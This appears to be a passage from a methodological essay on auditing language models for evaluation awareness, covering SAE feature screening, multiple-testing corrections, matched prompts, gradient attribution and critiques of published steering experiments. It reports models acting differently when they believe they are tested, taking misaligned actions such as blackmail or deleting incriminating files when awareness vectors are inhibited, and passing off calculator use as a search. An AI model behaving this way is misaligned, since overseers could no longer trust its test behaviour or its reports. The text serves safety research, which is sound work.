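Suppose every one of the 32,768 features differs between the contexts by a tenth of a standard deviation. This gap is so small that, on any given feature, a random prompt from the higher-scoring context would outscore one from the other only about 53% of the time. BH at 10% would report about 470 features with 200 prompts per context, about 30,500 with 2,000, and practically all of them with 20,000. None of these findings would be a false positive, but the auditor would learn almost nothing from the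 list.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) provides direct evidence that this kind of confounding affects comparisons of testing with deployment. It examines linear probes trained to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions for evaluation and ordinary chat for deployment, so format and context vary together. The probes no longer generalised when the prompts' format changed, and the paper concludes that their signal came largely from the structure of benchmarks.

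### Features that follow words instead of reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, presented at ICML in 2026, Ma, Liang and colleagues show how widespread this problem can be among top-ranked SAE features. They compared features on texts containing step-by-step reasoning and on general web text, and took the 100 with the largest standardised difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In the main experiments, these features differed by an average of 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, so they clearly separated the two kinds of text.

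The researchers then inserted a few of each feature's strongest trigger words into the web text, sometimes with the words that usually precede them. These insertions should hardly affect a feature that represents reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination became significantly more active, by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

For 248 of the remaining features, a language model proposed what each one detects and wrote counterexamples. Some contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature, and they counted only if they reached more than half of its strongest activation on the original reasoning texts. Others paraphrased reasoning and were meant to keep the feature's activation below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We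 are given".

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Reasoning can take many forms, while a word like "wait" is much the same each time. In their simplified model, the word is one direction, and the variation in reasoning is spread across many directions, each with a little activity. The SAE's penalty on total activation removes small values more readily than one large value, so the SAE keeps the word and loses most of the variation.

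The test is hard to pass because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. A positive control, such as a feature already known to follow its concept, would show whether any feature can pass. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning may be spread over many features, a possibility that testing single features cannot rule out.

An auditor could adapt both tests by inserting phrases such as "choose the correct answer" into real conversations and rewriting benchmark questions as casual requests. A feature that activates on the altered conversations but not on the rewritten questions is responding to the wording of benchmarks.

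### Matched prompts

A better approach is to remove the confounding before the audit by writing prompts that differ only in the cue to the context. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a 2×2 design, which crosses context with format. Here is an invented example with the average activation of one feature:

| | Test context | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | 6.0 | 5.8 |
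| Chat format | 1.4 | 1.2 |

An audit that compares benchmark questions with real chat yields only 6.0 and 1.2, a gap of 4.8. The full table shows that format accounts for 4.6 of this gap and context for 0.2. Varying format and context independently can also reveal a context signal that the usual comparison obscures. Nayan and colleagues cite an earlier result in which probes trained on paired prompts of this kind detected context and not just format.

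The auditor can write two versions of every request that differ only in a sentence such as "This request is part of an evaluation" or "This request comes from a customer". Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. If a feature's values on the two versions have a correlation of 0.8, the auditor needs a fifth as many prompts per context as with unrelated prompts.

However, a feature for the word "evaluation" will fire on one version and not the other, regardless of how the model interprets the sentence. The auditor therefore needs many different cues, including some that don't mention testing directly, and should check that a feature found with one set of cues also responds to others. To claim that the feature responds to testing in general, the auditor must treat each pair of cues as one unit. By the earlier calculation for families of tasks, a feature would need at least 21 pairs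 of cues to pass Bonferroni across the dictionary.

Matched prompts also narrow the question, because a model that is told "This request is part of an evaluation" might react differently from one that infers it is being tested.

### Where can auditors get realistic prompts?

Matched pairs are most useful when the requests resemble those a deployed model receives. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a source of such requests. Its method, Deployment Simulation, predicts how often a new model will misbehave after release. Researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove its last response and have the new model write a replacement. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The study examined outputs, not internal features, but an auditor could run the same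 conversations through an SAE.

When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as production or evaluation, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluation, compared with almost 100% for traditional tests such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. These labels are the model's stated answers, so the similar rates for real and simulated traffic do not show that its internal activations are the same on both.

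An auditor can address the confounding by starting from real conversations and creating a test version and a deployment version of each. Comparing a benchmark with simulated deployment conversations would not remove the confounding, because the two would still differ in format and topic.

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's traffic, so OpenAI repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Heidari and colleagues used for their deployment prompts. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data.

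Real conversations are also only a sample of what users do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) excluded business customers, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. It also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. An auditor could compare features between weeks of deployment to see how much they vary without any change of context.

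The environment around a conversation can also affect the model's behaviour. The largest error in predicting GPT-5.4's behaviour was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as in how tools worked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. An auditor should therefore give the model the same tools and system prompt in both contexts, or the features may respond to the difference in set-up.

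### Subtracting what the text alone reveals

When matched prompts are unavailable, an auditor can try to measure how much of the difference is visible in the text itself. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) presents a method of this kind for a different problem, benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. The method trains a linear probe at each layer to distinguish suspect questions from questions the model has not seen. A probe will use any difference between the two sets, including style, so Braun compares the probe with a classifier that receives only "nuisance" information, such as text length, short character sequences, the share of digits, and how predictable the text is to an unrelated model.

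Braun found in simulations that the obvious measure, the probe's accuracy minus the nuisance classifier's accuracy, fails badly because a classifier with more inputs is harder to train on the same number of questions. Adding variables to the nuisance set therefore lowers the classifier's accuracy and makes the model's activations look more informative by comparison.

His alternative is to ask how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to read at later layers, so he needs a baseline for this. He divides other unseen questions into two groups that differ in surface features, trains probes to separate them, and subtracts the resulting accuracies:

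$$T = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \left(A_\ell - A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\right), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

$A_\ell$ is the accuracy at layer $\ell$ for the real comparison, and $A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}$ is the accuracy for the two unseen groups. The weights $w_\ell$ sum to zero, so a constant subtracted from every layer, such as the nuisance classifier's accuracy, cancels out. The table shows how often different versions found contamination in simulated data that had none; the nominal rate is 5%.

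| Simpler choice | False positives | Braun's choice | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the accuracy of a large nuisance classifier | 99% | Compare layers | 2.5% |
| Assume surface differences are equally visible at all layers | 72% | Subtract the placebo | 5% |
| Use half as many questions for the placebo | 22% | Use equal numbers | 7% |
| Resample questions but keep the trained probe | Up to 9% | Retrain the probe after each shuffle | 2% to 2.5% |

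On real language models, the correction was too uncertain. Braun ran four audits on models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. When he recalculated the placebo with different random splits, its contribution to *T* varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as *T* did under shuffled labels. His only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for the uncertainty of the correction, and he reached no verdict under his protocol. An auditor who subtracts an estimated format effect from a context gap also has to include the error of the estimate.

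The method also cannot carry over unchanged. Braun requires that, without contamination, nobody could use the text to distinguish the two sets better than by guessing. Contamination tests can meet this requirement because a question's text does not reveal whether the model has seen it. In a context contrast, the text is usually the model's only source of information about the context. A text classifier that can read every cue might therefore distinguish the contexts exactly as well as the model's activations do, and the method would then find no excess even if the model recognises tests.

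The auditor therefore has to decide which properties of the text are nuisances and which are legitimate cues. Some nuisances, such as length, are easy to remove beforehand. Braun divides the texts into ten length bands and drops texts so that both sets have the same number in each band. The same step would work for prompts in an audit.

### Testing for a minimum difference

Even matched prompts can leave thousands of tiny differences, because changing one sentence slightly affects many features. An auditor can set these aside by testing a minimum-effect null hypothesis, which states that the true difference is no larger than a chosen value $d_0$. If $\hat d_j$ is the measured difference for feature *j* in standard deviations, the test statistic is

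$$z_j = \frac{|\hat d_j| - d_0}{\mathrm{SE}(\hat d_j)}$$

and the p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z_j$. The auditor then applies BH or another correction as usual. With $d_0$ = 0.2 and 2,000 prompts per context, features that truly differ by 0.1 would practically never pass. Adding prompts makes them even less likely to pass, whereas an ordinary test would eventually report them all.

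Testing against a minimum difference lowers power when the true difference is near that minimum. Suppose a feature truly differs by 0.5 standard deviations and the auditor has 200 prompts per context. At the earlier cut-off of 0.00027, an ordinary test would detect the difference about 91% of the time, but a test against a minimum of 0.2 would detect it only about 32% of the time. The auditor would need about 520 prompts per context to detect it 91% of the time with the second test.

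Reporting features with a small p-value and a measured difference above a threshold is weaker than testing whether the true difference exceeds that threshold. Ma and colleagues used this weaker rule, calling a feature "token-driven" if the inserted words raised its activation by at least 0.8 standard deviations with a p-value below 0.01. A feature with a true effect just under 0.8 would still qualify nearly half the time. A plain permutation test is also unsuitable, because shuffling the labels simulates no difference rather than a small one. The auditor can instead base the test on standard errors, after checking them in a same-context control.

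The auditor has to choose $d_0$ before making the comparison. One option is to compare two sources of deployment prompts and set $d_0$ at the 99th percentile of the feature differences between them. A feature would then count only if it differed more between testing and deployment than 99% of features differ between the two sources. Efron's empirical null can have a similar effect when small differences are widespread, but it doesn't let the auditor choose how large a difference must be to count.

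Requiring a minimum effect size does not remove large differences caused by format. Feature 15800 in the analysis by Nayan and colleagues, which seems to reflect the wording of benchmark questions, could easily meet that minimum. Only a better choice of prompts can deal with a feature like this.

### Activation does not determine influence

Even if matched prompts show that a feature really responds to the context, the model may not use that feature. Heidari and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt activated the direction that separates evaluation from deployment, and how much awareness of testing the model expressed in its answer. For individual prompts, the two measures were related about as weakly as they were for random directions.

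Guo, Li and Chen analysed this gap between association and use mathematically in the paper that includes the example about Turkey. They ask how much a model's output changes when a researcher edits its activations, for instance by removing a feature. For small edits, the average change is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\, \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where *H* contains the activations, *F* is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and Δ is the edit. The gradient ∇*F* gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each activation. Guo and colleagues call α the intervention attribution.

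They proved that activations and outputs recorded on natural prompts do not generally determine α. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first activation gives a slope of 1, yet changing that activation alone has no effect. Someone with only the recorded values could not distinguish this model from one whose output depends on the first activation. More prompts would not help, because the two activations would be equal on those too.

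Every method that ranks features by activation has this limitation, including correlations, differences in averages and the tests that BH corrects. An intervention usually moves the activations in a direction in which they do not vary across natural prompts, so the activations on those prompts provide no information about its effect. In the paper's experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the variation observed among the prompts, partly because each comparison used at most eleven prompts.

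An auditor with access to the weights can calculate the gradient directly, with one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested this on four models with eleven tasks. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe did so in only 17% to 35%.

The probe scored below the 50% expected from random guessing partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In three of the models, about a third of the selected features had almost no predicted effect despite a noticeable attribution. The probe read only the last token, and nearly all of these features never fired there. The scoring rule doesn't fully explain the low score, because such features were rare in Llama-3.1-8B and the probe was still right only 35% of the time. However, that model had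 few selected features, and the study examined only one layer per model.

The gradient's predictions became less accurate as the researchers steered more strongly. It predicted small steering effects almost perfectly, and it usually gave the right direction when the researchers added as much of a feature as its highest observed activation. At five times that amount, most predictions were off by more than half the size of the real effect.

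To apply this to an audit, the auditor has to name an output, such as the log-probability that the model refuses a request. The edit could set a feature on test prompts to its average value on deployment prompts. If the feature fires at one token, the approximate effect is

$$\alpha_j = \mathbb{E}\left[(r_j - z_j)\, d_j^{\top}\, \nabla F\right]$$

where $z_j$ is its value on a test prompt, $r_j$ is its average on deployment prompts and $d_j$ is its direction. This estimates how much of the difference in behaviour the difference in the feature could produce. A feature can have a large context gap and an effect near zero, or a small gap and a substantial effect.

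### Ablation compared with matched controls

Intervening on a feature gives stronger evidence than a gradient, but it also needs a comparison, because changing any active feature may disturb the model. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with three supposed reasoning features, adding twice each feature's highest activation. Steering with one of them lowered accuracy on difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. They describe the steering results as minimal changes or losses in accuracy, but this loss is large. It is not evidence that the feature carries reasoning, because steering that strongly could damage many abilities.

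*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes an experiment with better comparisons. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and assigned each feature the next word that was most overrepresented where the feature fired. They used 60% of the text to train the SAEs, 20% to assign the words and 20% to test the features. From each layer, they took the 150 features most strongly associated with their assigned words.

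They then removed each feature's contribution and measured how much worse the model became at predicting its assigned word *C*, compared with other words:

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}(\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C})}$$

Here Δ*L* is the increase in prediction error. A feature passed if *S* exceeded 1.96 and the model became worse at predicting *C*. Each feature had up to three matched controls, which were features from the same layer with similar activity but different assigned words.

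Of the 405 features the researchers could test this way, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The association was therefore informative, but the test did not confirm the suggested effect for more than half of the features. Earlier in the study, all 16 deliberately meaningless features had failed the association test. A method can therefore reject every meaningless feature in a check like this and still select many features without a confirmed effect.

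The ablation test may have missed some effects. The researchers tried it on directions calculated from the gradient, which should affect the chosen word. In Pythia-160M, it detected 90% of these directions. In Pythia-410M, removing them often hurt other words more than the chosen one, so the researchers could not use these controls to measure the test's sensitivity. A second test activated features where they are normally inactive. Of the 405 features, 65% passed this test and 70% passed at least one of the two. The second test had no matched controls.

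The threshold of 1.96 is not adjusted for the number of tests. If no feature had an effect and *S* followed a standard normal curve, about 10 of the 405 features would pass by chance. Since 183 passed, chance could account for about 5.5% of them, and all 183 would also have passed BH at 10%. If only 15 had passed, chance could have accounted for about two-thirds of them.

The researchers fixed a plan before the first comparison with matched controls but changed several parts of the analysis after seeing the result. The original analysis gave pass rates of 46% for the selected features and 7% for the controls, so the main conclusion does not depend on the changes. The treatment of rare words matters more, because 191 of the 600 selected features had too few examples in the final part of the text, and counting them as failures would lower the pass rate from 45% to 31%. Most of the 191 were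 assigned the same word fragment, the end of the name "Townsend", which appeared often in one article and never in the test data.

### A two-stage audit

An auditor can combine these methods by screening features on one set of prompts and testing the survivors with interventions on another:

1. Write matched prompts and divide them into two halves, keeping prompts from the same template together. Fix the minimum difference, the output of interest, the type of intervention and both error rates.
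2. On the first half, compare the contexts for every feature and apply a correction across the whole dictionary.
3. Choose matched controls for each surviving feature, and find a positive control that the intervention should detect.
4. On the second half, intervene on each survivor and measure how much more the output changes than it does for the controls.
5. Correct the second set of tests for the number of survivors.

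Screening makes the interventions practical. To test the 89 features that pass, with three controls each, on 200 prompts, the auditor needs about 71,000 model runs. Ablating all 32,768 features on the same prompts would take about 6.6 million runs, even without controls.

The second correction is necessary because the interventions can also produce chance findings. It only has to cover 89 tests, because the auditor chose the survivors without using the second half of the prompts. The Bonferroni cut-off is therefore about 0.0006, compared with 0.0000015 for the full dictionary. An auditor who wants to add prompts at this stage can use e-BH, as Khera did for ablations.

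Limiting the FDR to 10% in both the screen and the intervention test does not guarantee a 10% limit for the combined claim that a feature differs between contexts and affects the output. Suppose the screen reports 89 features, of which 9 do not really differ. Some of those 9 may still strongly affect the output in both contexts. If all 9 are among 30 features that pass the intervention test, 30% of the features on the final list do not really differ between contexts.

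To avoid this, the auditor can test the context difference again on the second half and keep the larger of the two p-values for each feature. The larger p-value is valid for the null hypothesis that at least one of the two effects is absent. The table shows invented results for four of the 89 surviving features.

| Feature | p-value for context difference | p-value for intervention | Larger p-value |
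|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| C | 0.0002 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.00001 | 0.30 |

If the other 85 features all have large p-values, BH at 10% reports A and B. It leaves out C, which responds to the context but has no confirmed effect on this output, and D, which affects the output but has no confirmed difference between contexts.

A screen based on activation can miss features with small gaps but large effects. In the first stage, the auditor could instead rank features by the gradient estimate, which takes one backward pass per prompt for the whole dictionary. The second stage would stay the same.

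An intervention cannot compensate for badly matched prompts. If the test prompts contain numbered answer options and the deployment prompts do not, a feature for numbered options could pass both stages because it differs between the two sets and changes how the model answers. This would show that the model uses the feature, but not that the model responds to being tested.

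## How have published audits guarded against chance findings?

Anthropic publishes system cards that report how it tested each model. The cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describe audits in which researchers scanned SAE features and then steered the model. The researchers compared their findings with control datasets or random vectors, and chose which features to pursue by reading labels and examples. Anthropic does not mention correcting for the number of features or vectors in these experiments, so it is unclear whether the researchers did.

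| Model and step | What the researchers compared | How they chose features or vectors | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, scan | An early snapshot and the final model | Four features picked by hand from the ten largest increases on each dataset | Random documents, generic chat questions |
| Sonnet 4.5, steering | The model with and without each of 14 vectors | Four from the scan, six by ad hoc methods, four from pairs of prompts | Ten random SAE features |
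| Opus 4.5, scan | Several snapshots | Top ten features, inspected by hand | None described |
| Opus 4.5, steering | The model with and without each vector | Several SAE features picked by hand, four vectors from pairs of prompts | Random SAE features |
| Opus 4.6, scan | Several snapshots | Top features, inspected by hand | None described |
| Opus 4.6, steering | The model with and without each vector | Four vectors from pairs of prompts | Several vectors from neutral pairs of sentences |

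The scans compare a model with its earlier versions, not testing with deployment. A step in the Opus 4.5 audit came closest to that second comparison. Anthropic looked for features to steer by listing those that best separated transcripts of a model being evaluated from transcripts of a model not being evaluated. The researchers then picked notable features from the list.

### Ranking a million features

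For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that it also worked on other snapshots, then looked for the features whose average activation had changed most. The feature numbers in the card go up to 1,016,802, so the SAE probably has more than a million features. Ranking them by change will always produce a top ten, even if nothing has really changed.

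The control datasets help with this. Activations barely changed on random documents like those in the model's original training data. They changed a lot on generic chat questions, but mostly for features that respond to the layout of a conversation. A feature that Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content" had one of the ten largest increases on each of the four sets of misalignment tests, but not on the chat questions.

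If the four rankings were random and independent, the chance that any of a million features would reach the top ten in all of them would be about one in 100 trillion. The real rankings use the same two snapshots and similar scenarios, so the evidence against chance is weaker than it would be if the rankings were independent, but chance is still a poor explanation. A more serious possibility is that the feature responds to something else the scenarios share, such as office emails or instructions for using tools. Testing this would require another control set of harmless tasks with the same emails and tools.

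The researchers singled out the features for fake content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and "rationalism and AI safety". These four fill 10 of the 40 places in the four lists. Many of the other places went to features for document structure, word fragments or data-file punctuation. A feature for sexual roleplay appeared in three of the lists and ranked first on the tests about financial crime, where that label makes little sense. The researchers did not include that feature in their steering experiments. Anyone who reads such a list with a hypothesis already in mind will find some labels that fit it.

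In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a set of online notes, Hua, who was running similar experiments, asks what share of all the features that might relate to evaluation awareness rose during training. If the dictionary had 1,000 such features and 500 rose while 500 fell, four large increases would be weak evidence that the model had become more aware of tests in general. If 900 had risen, the four would be part of a trend. To make the count fair, the researchers would have to decide which labels qualify before looking at the changes, and compare the result with the share of equally active features in general that rose.

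Readers cannot check the selection as easily for the next two models, because Anthropic printed only the more notable features. For Opus 4.5, the table of increases shows seven of the 50 entries in the top-ten lists for five datasets. Three of the seven are the same feature, for storytelling prose. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly treat the scenarios as stories, but says the significance of the trend is unclear. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again gives selected examples and reports no particularly concerning patterns.

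A tool can also filter the list of features before an auditing agent sees it. One tool in *AuditBench*, for example, discards features that look syntactic. In a comparison of testing with deployment, those features could be the best evidence that the two sets of prompts differ mainly in format. An auditor could keep the filter but report the number of discarded features to the agent.

### Ten random directions

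A feature can grow during training without affecting what the model does, so the researchers also ran steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5. They "inhibited" each vector by subtracting a multiple of it from the activations at every token. Ten of their 14 vectors were SAE features. The other four were differences between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

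The main test used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 never took a misaligned action, and in over 80% of scenarios it mentioned that it might be in a test. Inhibiting any of the 14 vectors made these mentions less common. With some vectors, the model also took misaligned actions, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same size as the other SAE features. These reduced the mentions by less and never led to a misaligned action.

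Anthropic uses this comparison to argue against the explanation that any strong enough push makes the model misbehave. The strength of that argument depends on the number of random features. If they are treated like the shuffles in a permutation test, the p-value of an evaluation feature cannot be below 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of random features. With ten random features, this minimum is about 0.09, so no single evaluation feature can be significant at the 0.05 level, however large its effect, and reaching that level would take at least 19.

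Trying several vectors makes the problem worse. If ten evaluation features behaved like ten random ones, the largest of the 20 effects would belong to an evaluation feature half the time. The table shows how this probability grows, and how many random vectors an auditor needs before any one vector can pass a Bonferroni correction at 5%.

| Evaluation vectors tried | Chance that one of them beats all ten random vectors, if none is special | Random vectors needed for one to pass Bonferroni |
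|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 19 |
| 4 | 29% | 79 |
| 10 | 50% | 199 |
| 14 | 58% | 279 |

A test of the whole group needs far fewer random features. Suppose four of the ten evaluation features led to misaligned actions and none of the ten random features did. If the two groups were interchangeable, all four would fall into the evaluation group only about 4% of the time. An auditor could then claim that evaluation features tend to have more effect than random ones, without saying which of them do.

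The ranking also ignores the size of the effects. A rate of 8% is well above zero, but the 100 scenarios are themselves a sample. If a vector turns eight acceptable responses into misaligned ones and none the other way, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.008, the probability that all eight changes would go the same way if both directions were equally likely. Multiplying by 14, the number of vectors, gives 0.11. Nine changes would give 0.055. Most of the vectors with any effect had rates of 1% to 5%, and five changes have a p-value of 0.06 even without a correction. The results are more convincing taken together than for any single vector, although the same few scenarios might account for the effects of several vectors.

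Random features are also a weak control because a random feature from a dictionary of a million is probably inactive in these scenarios, while the top-ranked features are active. Removing a feature the model is using may disturb it more than pushing it in an unrelated direction. A better control would be a feature that is just as active in the scenarios but unrelated to testing, like the matched controls in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*. The researchers' lists contain candidates, such as the features for document structure. The researchers also scaled the four vectors from pairs of prompts separately, so the random features are not directly comparable to those vectors.

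The choice of steering strength can also favour the evaluation vectors. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers tuned it by hand to get the largest observable effects without seriously degrading the model's responses. If they tuned it using the evaluation vectors' effects, they tested the random features at a strength that suited the evaluation vectors. For the two Opus models, they instead used roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible, which largely avoids this bias.

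Other tests gave mixed results. Steering led to misaligned actions in one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research. If three scenarios changed, all in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.25. Steering led to no misaligned actions in the tests about financial crime. An earlier snapshot was more sensitive to steering than the final model. If the researchers tried all 14 vectors on each combination of snapshot and test, and measured both misaligned actions and mentions of testing, they made about 140 comparisons.

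They also steered Sonnet 4.5 during 50 longer conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke misbehaviour. Here the random features also had visible effects, but the strongest evaluation vectors had effects well outside the random features' range. The two that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour were the feature for fake content and the vector for fictional versus real scenarios.

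### When random features have a similar effect

The Opus 4.5 audit shows how a random control can change a conclusion. Inhibiting evaluation vectors in the longer conversations made the model mention testing less often and misbehave slightly more. Random SAE features had similar but weaker effects, and Anthropic concluded that some of the increase in misbehavior, though probably not all of it, came from steering itself. Without the control, the result would have looked like the one for Sonnet 4.5.

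The comparison with random features mattered even more in tests of whether the model would help deceive a user or agree with a user's false beliefs. Several evaluation vectors made the scores worse than the unsteered model's, but others improved them, and random features sometimes changed them by as much. Anthropic therefore judged that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on these tests. An auditor who looked only at the vectors that made the scores worse could have reported that a severe effect was likely.

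In a blackmail test, some evaluation vectors slightly increased misaligned actions, while the random features did not. Two related tests showed no change. A multiple-testing correction would be most useful for a result like this, where one small effect stands out among several vectors and tests. The researchers no longer rely on these three tests as their main evidence about such behaviour, because the model often recognises them as tests.

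Hua noticed that some points in the charts for this model were based on fewer than 100 observations and wondered whether the researchers had dropped incoherent responses. For Sonnet 4.5, they did exclude transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. Excluding responses can change the rates. If a vector produces 100 responses, of which eight are misaligned and 20 others are garbled, the misalignment rate is 8% with the garbled ones included and 10% without them. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by reporting both rates.

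### One vector out of four

For Opus 4.6, the researchers steered with only four evaluation vectors, all made from pairs of prompts. They made the control vectors the same way from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These controls resemble the evaluation vectors more than random SAE features would, because both come from small differences in wording.

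One of the four vectors had a clear effect in the longer conversations. It comes from two prompts, one describing the model as undergoing testing and the other describing it as talking with a user. Inhibiting this vector made the model mention testing less often and cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Anthropic concludes that the model may be more willing to assist with harmful misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. It also offers the alternative explanation that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and would do so in deployment too.

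The strength of this evidence depends on when the researchers chose the vector. They had used the same pair of prompts for both earlier models. If they had chosen the vector beforehand, 19 controls would be enough for a p-value of 0.05. If they picked it because it had the largest effect of the four, they would need 79 controls to pass a Bonferroni correction. Anthropic mentions "several" controls. In the longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5, the vector for fictional versus real scenarios had been one of the strongest, but it had little effect on Opus 4.6. The two models may represent testing differently, or luck may partly determine which vector is strongest each time. Retesting only the winning vector on new scenarios would help distinguish these explanations.

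The same audit also tried to detect awareness that the model did not express. The researchers used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. They applied it to 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response in the blackmail test and counted the response as showing awareness if any description suggested it. By this measure, awareness was very common without steering. Steering reduced it substantially, but it remained fairly common.

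Flagging a response if any of its 50 descriptions mentions an evaluation is itself a multiple-testing problem. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation for 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would flag 64% of responses from a model with no awareness of being evaluated. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would still flag 22%. The drop under steering is easier to interpret than the high absolute rate, because the same rule applies with and without steering. To calibrate the rate, an auditor could run the oracle on ordinary conversations and require enough mentions per response that few of these conversations are flagged.

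### What does a steering vector change?

Even a vector that clearly outperforms random ones may not work by changing the model's awareness of tests. Hua suspects that the feature for fake or suspicious content affects refusals in another way. Suspicious content could make the model distrust the user and therefore refuse, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. This could happen even if the feature and refusal point in different directions, because a later layer could convert one into the other. Hua would be more convinced by steering with a direction unrelated to harmfulness.

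Anthropic considers a related explanation for Sonnet 4.5, that the vectors represent good or bad conduct as well as awareness of tests. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it less likely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the features' examples refer to ethical behaviour.

It is easier to tell whether steering works as intended when the model's behaviour is already known. Hua and his colleagues trained a model with 49 billion parameters to add type hints, a kind of optional annotation, to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. When they steered it towards deployment, the hints disappeared. The model is a positive control for steering, although it mainly responds to being told its context and cannot really infer it from subtler cues. Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in deployment, so a rise in its misaligned actions when steered does not show that this is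 its normal behaviour.

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted the model's behavior without steering. The researchers generated ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios with the earlier snapshot, because the final model mentioned testing too often. The four features from the scan predicted slightly better than chance which responses would mention testing. Among responses that did not mention it, they also weakly predicted which would be misaligned. Both results held when the researchers used only the activations on the prompts, so the features were not merely reflecting what the model had just written.

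A significance test for that last result should treat each of the 100 scenarios as one unit, because the ten responses to each scenario share one prompt. Anthropic stresses that the prediction is weak and the features explain only a small part of the variation.

### Is informal screening enough?

The best argument for informal screening is that a multiple-testing correction would add little to a comparison of two snapshots. Training changes practically every feature at least slightly, so with enough text almost all of them would pass a corrected test. Sorting features by the size of the change at least puts large changes first. The researchers then steered with only a few vectors, and a feature that ranked high by chance would usually have no special effect, so a false lead would mostly just waste time.

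Anthropic also had evidence that did not depend on choosing features. In a method called logit diff amplification, the researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one. A model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and the amplified score is

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and raising it above 0 exaggerates whatever changed. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing more often in the invented scenarios, and often earlier in its response. This is evidence, obtained without searching through a million features, that training had made the model more inclined to recognise tests, but it is not evidence that a particular feature is responsible.

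This defence covers the scan better than the steering experiments. The claim that a particular vector makes the model misbehave is specific, and it comes from a search over vectors, tests and steering strengths. The researchers also selected some of the six extra features for Sonnet 4.5 by looking at what was active when the model said it was in a test, so it is not surprising that inhibiting those features makes the model say so less often. The effect on misaligned actions is more informative because the researchers did not select the features for that effect.

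Tentative findings can also be stated more firmly when others repeat them. Anthropic describes the feature for fake content as having "increased significantly", without citing a statistical test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker describes the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as steering against features that became significantly more salient during training. Only four of the 14 vectors came from that ranking. Listeners could also easily take "significantly" to mean that the features had passed a statistical test.

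Developers could make such results easier to judge, even without a full statistical analysis, by reporting how many features and vectors they tried, publishing the complete top-ranked lists, and showing the result for every random vector. They could also use more controls, but testing 199 random features on the 100 invented scenarios would take 19,900 responses, compared with 1,000 for the ten that Anthropic used. For the 50 longer conversations, 199 controls would take 9,950 conversations, each with many turns. Naming one vector in advance and comparing it with 19 random ones would reduce that to 950.

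## What does an audit that finds nothing rule out?

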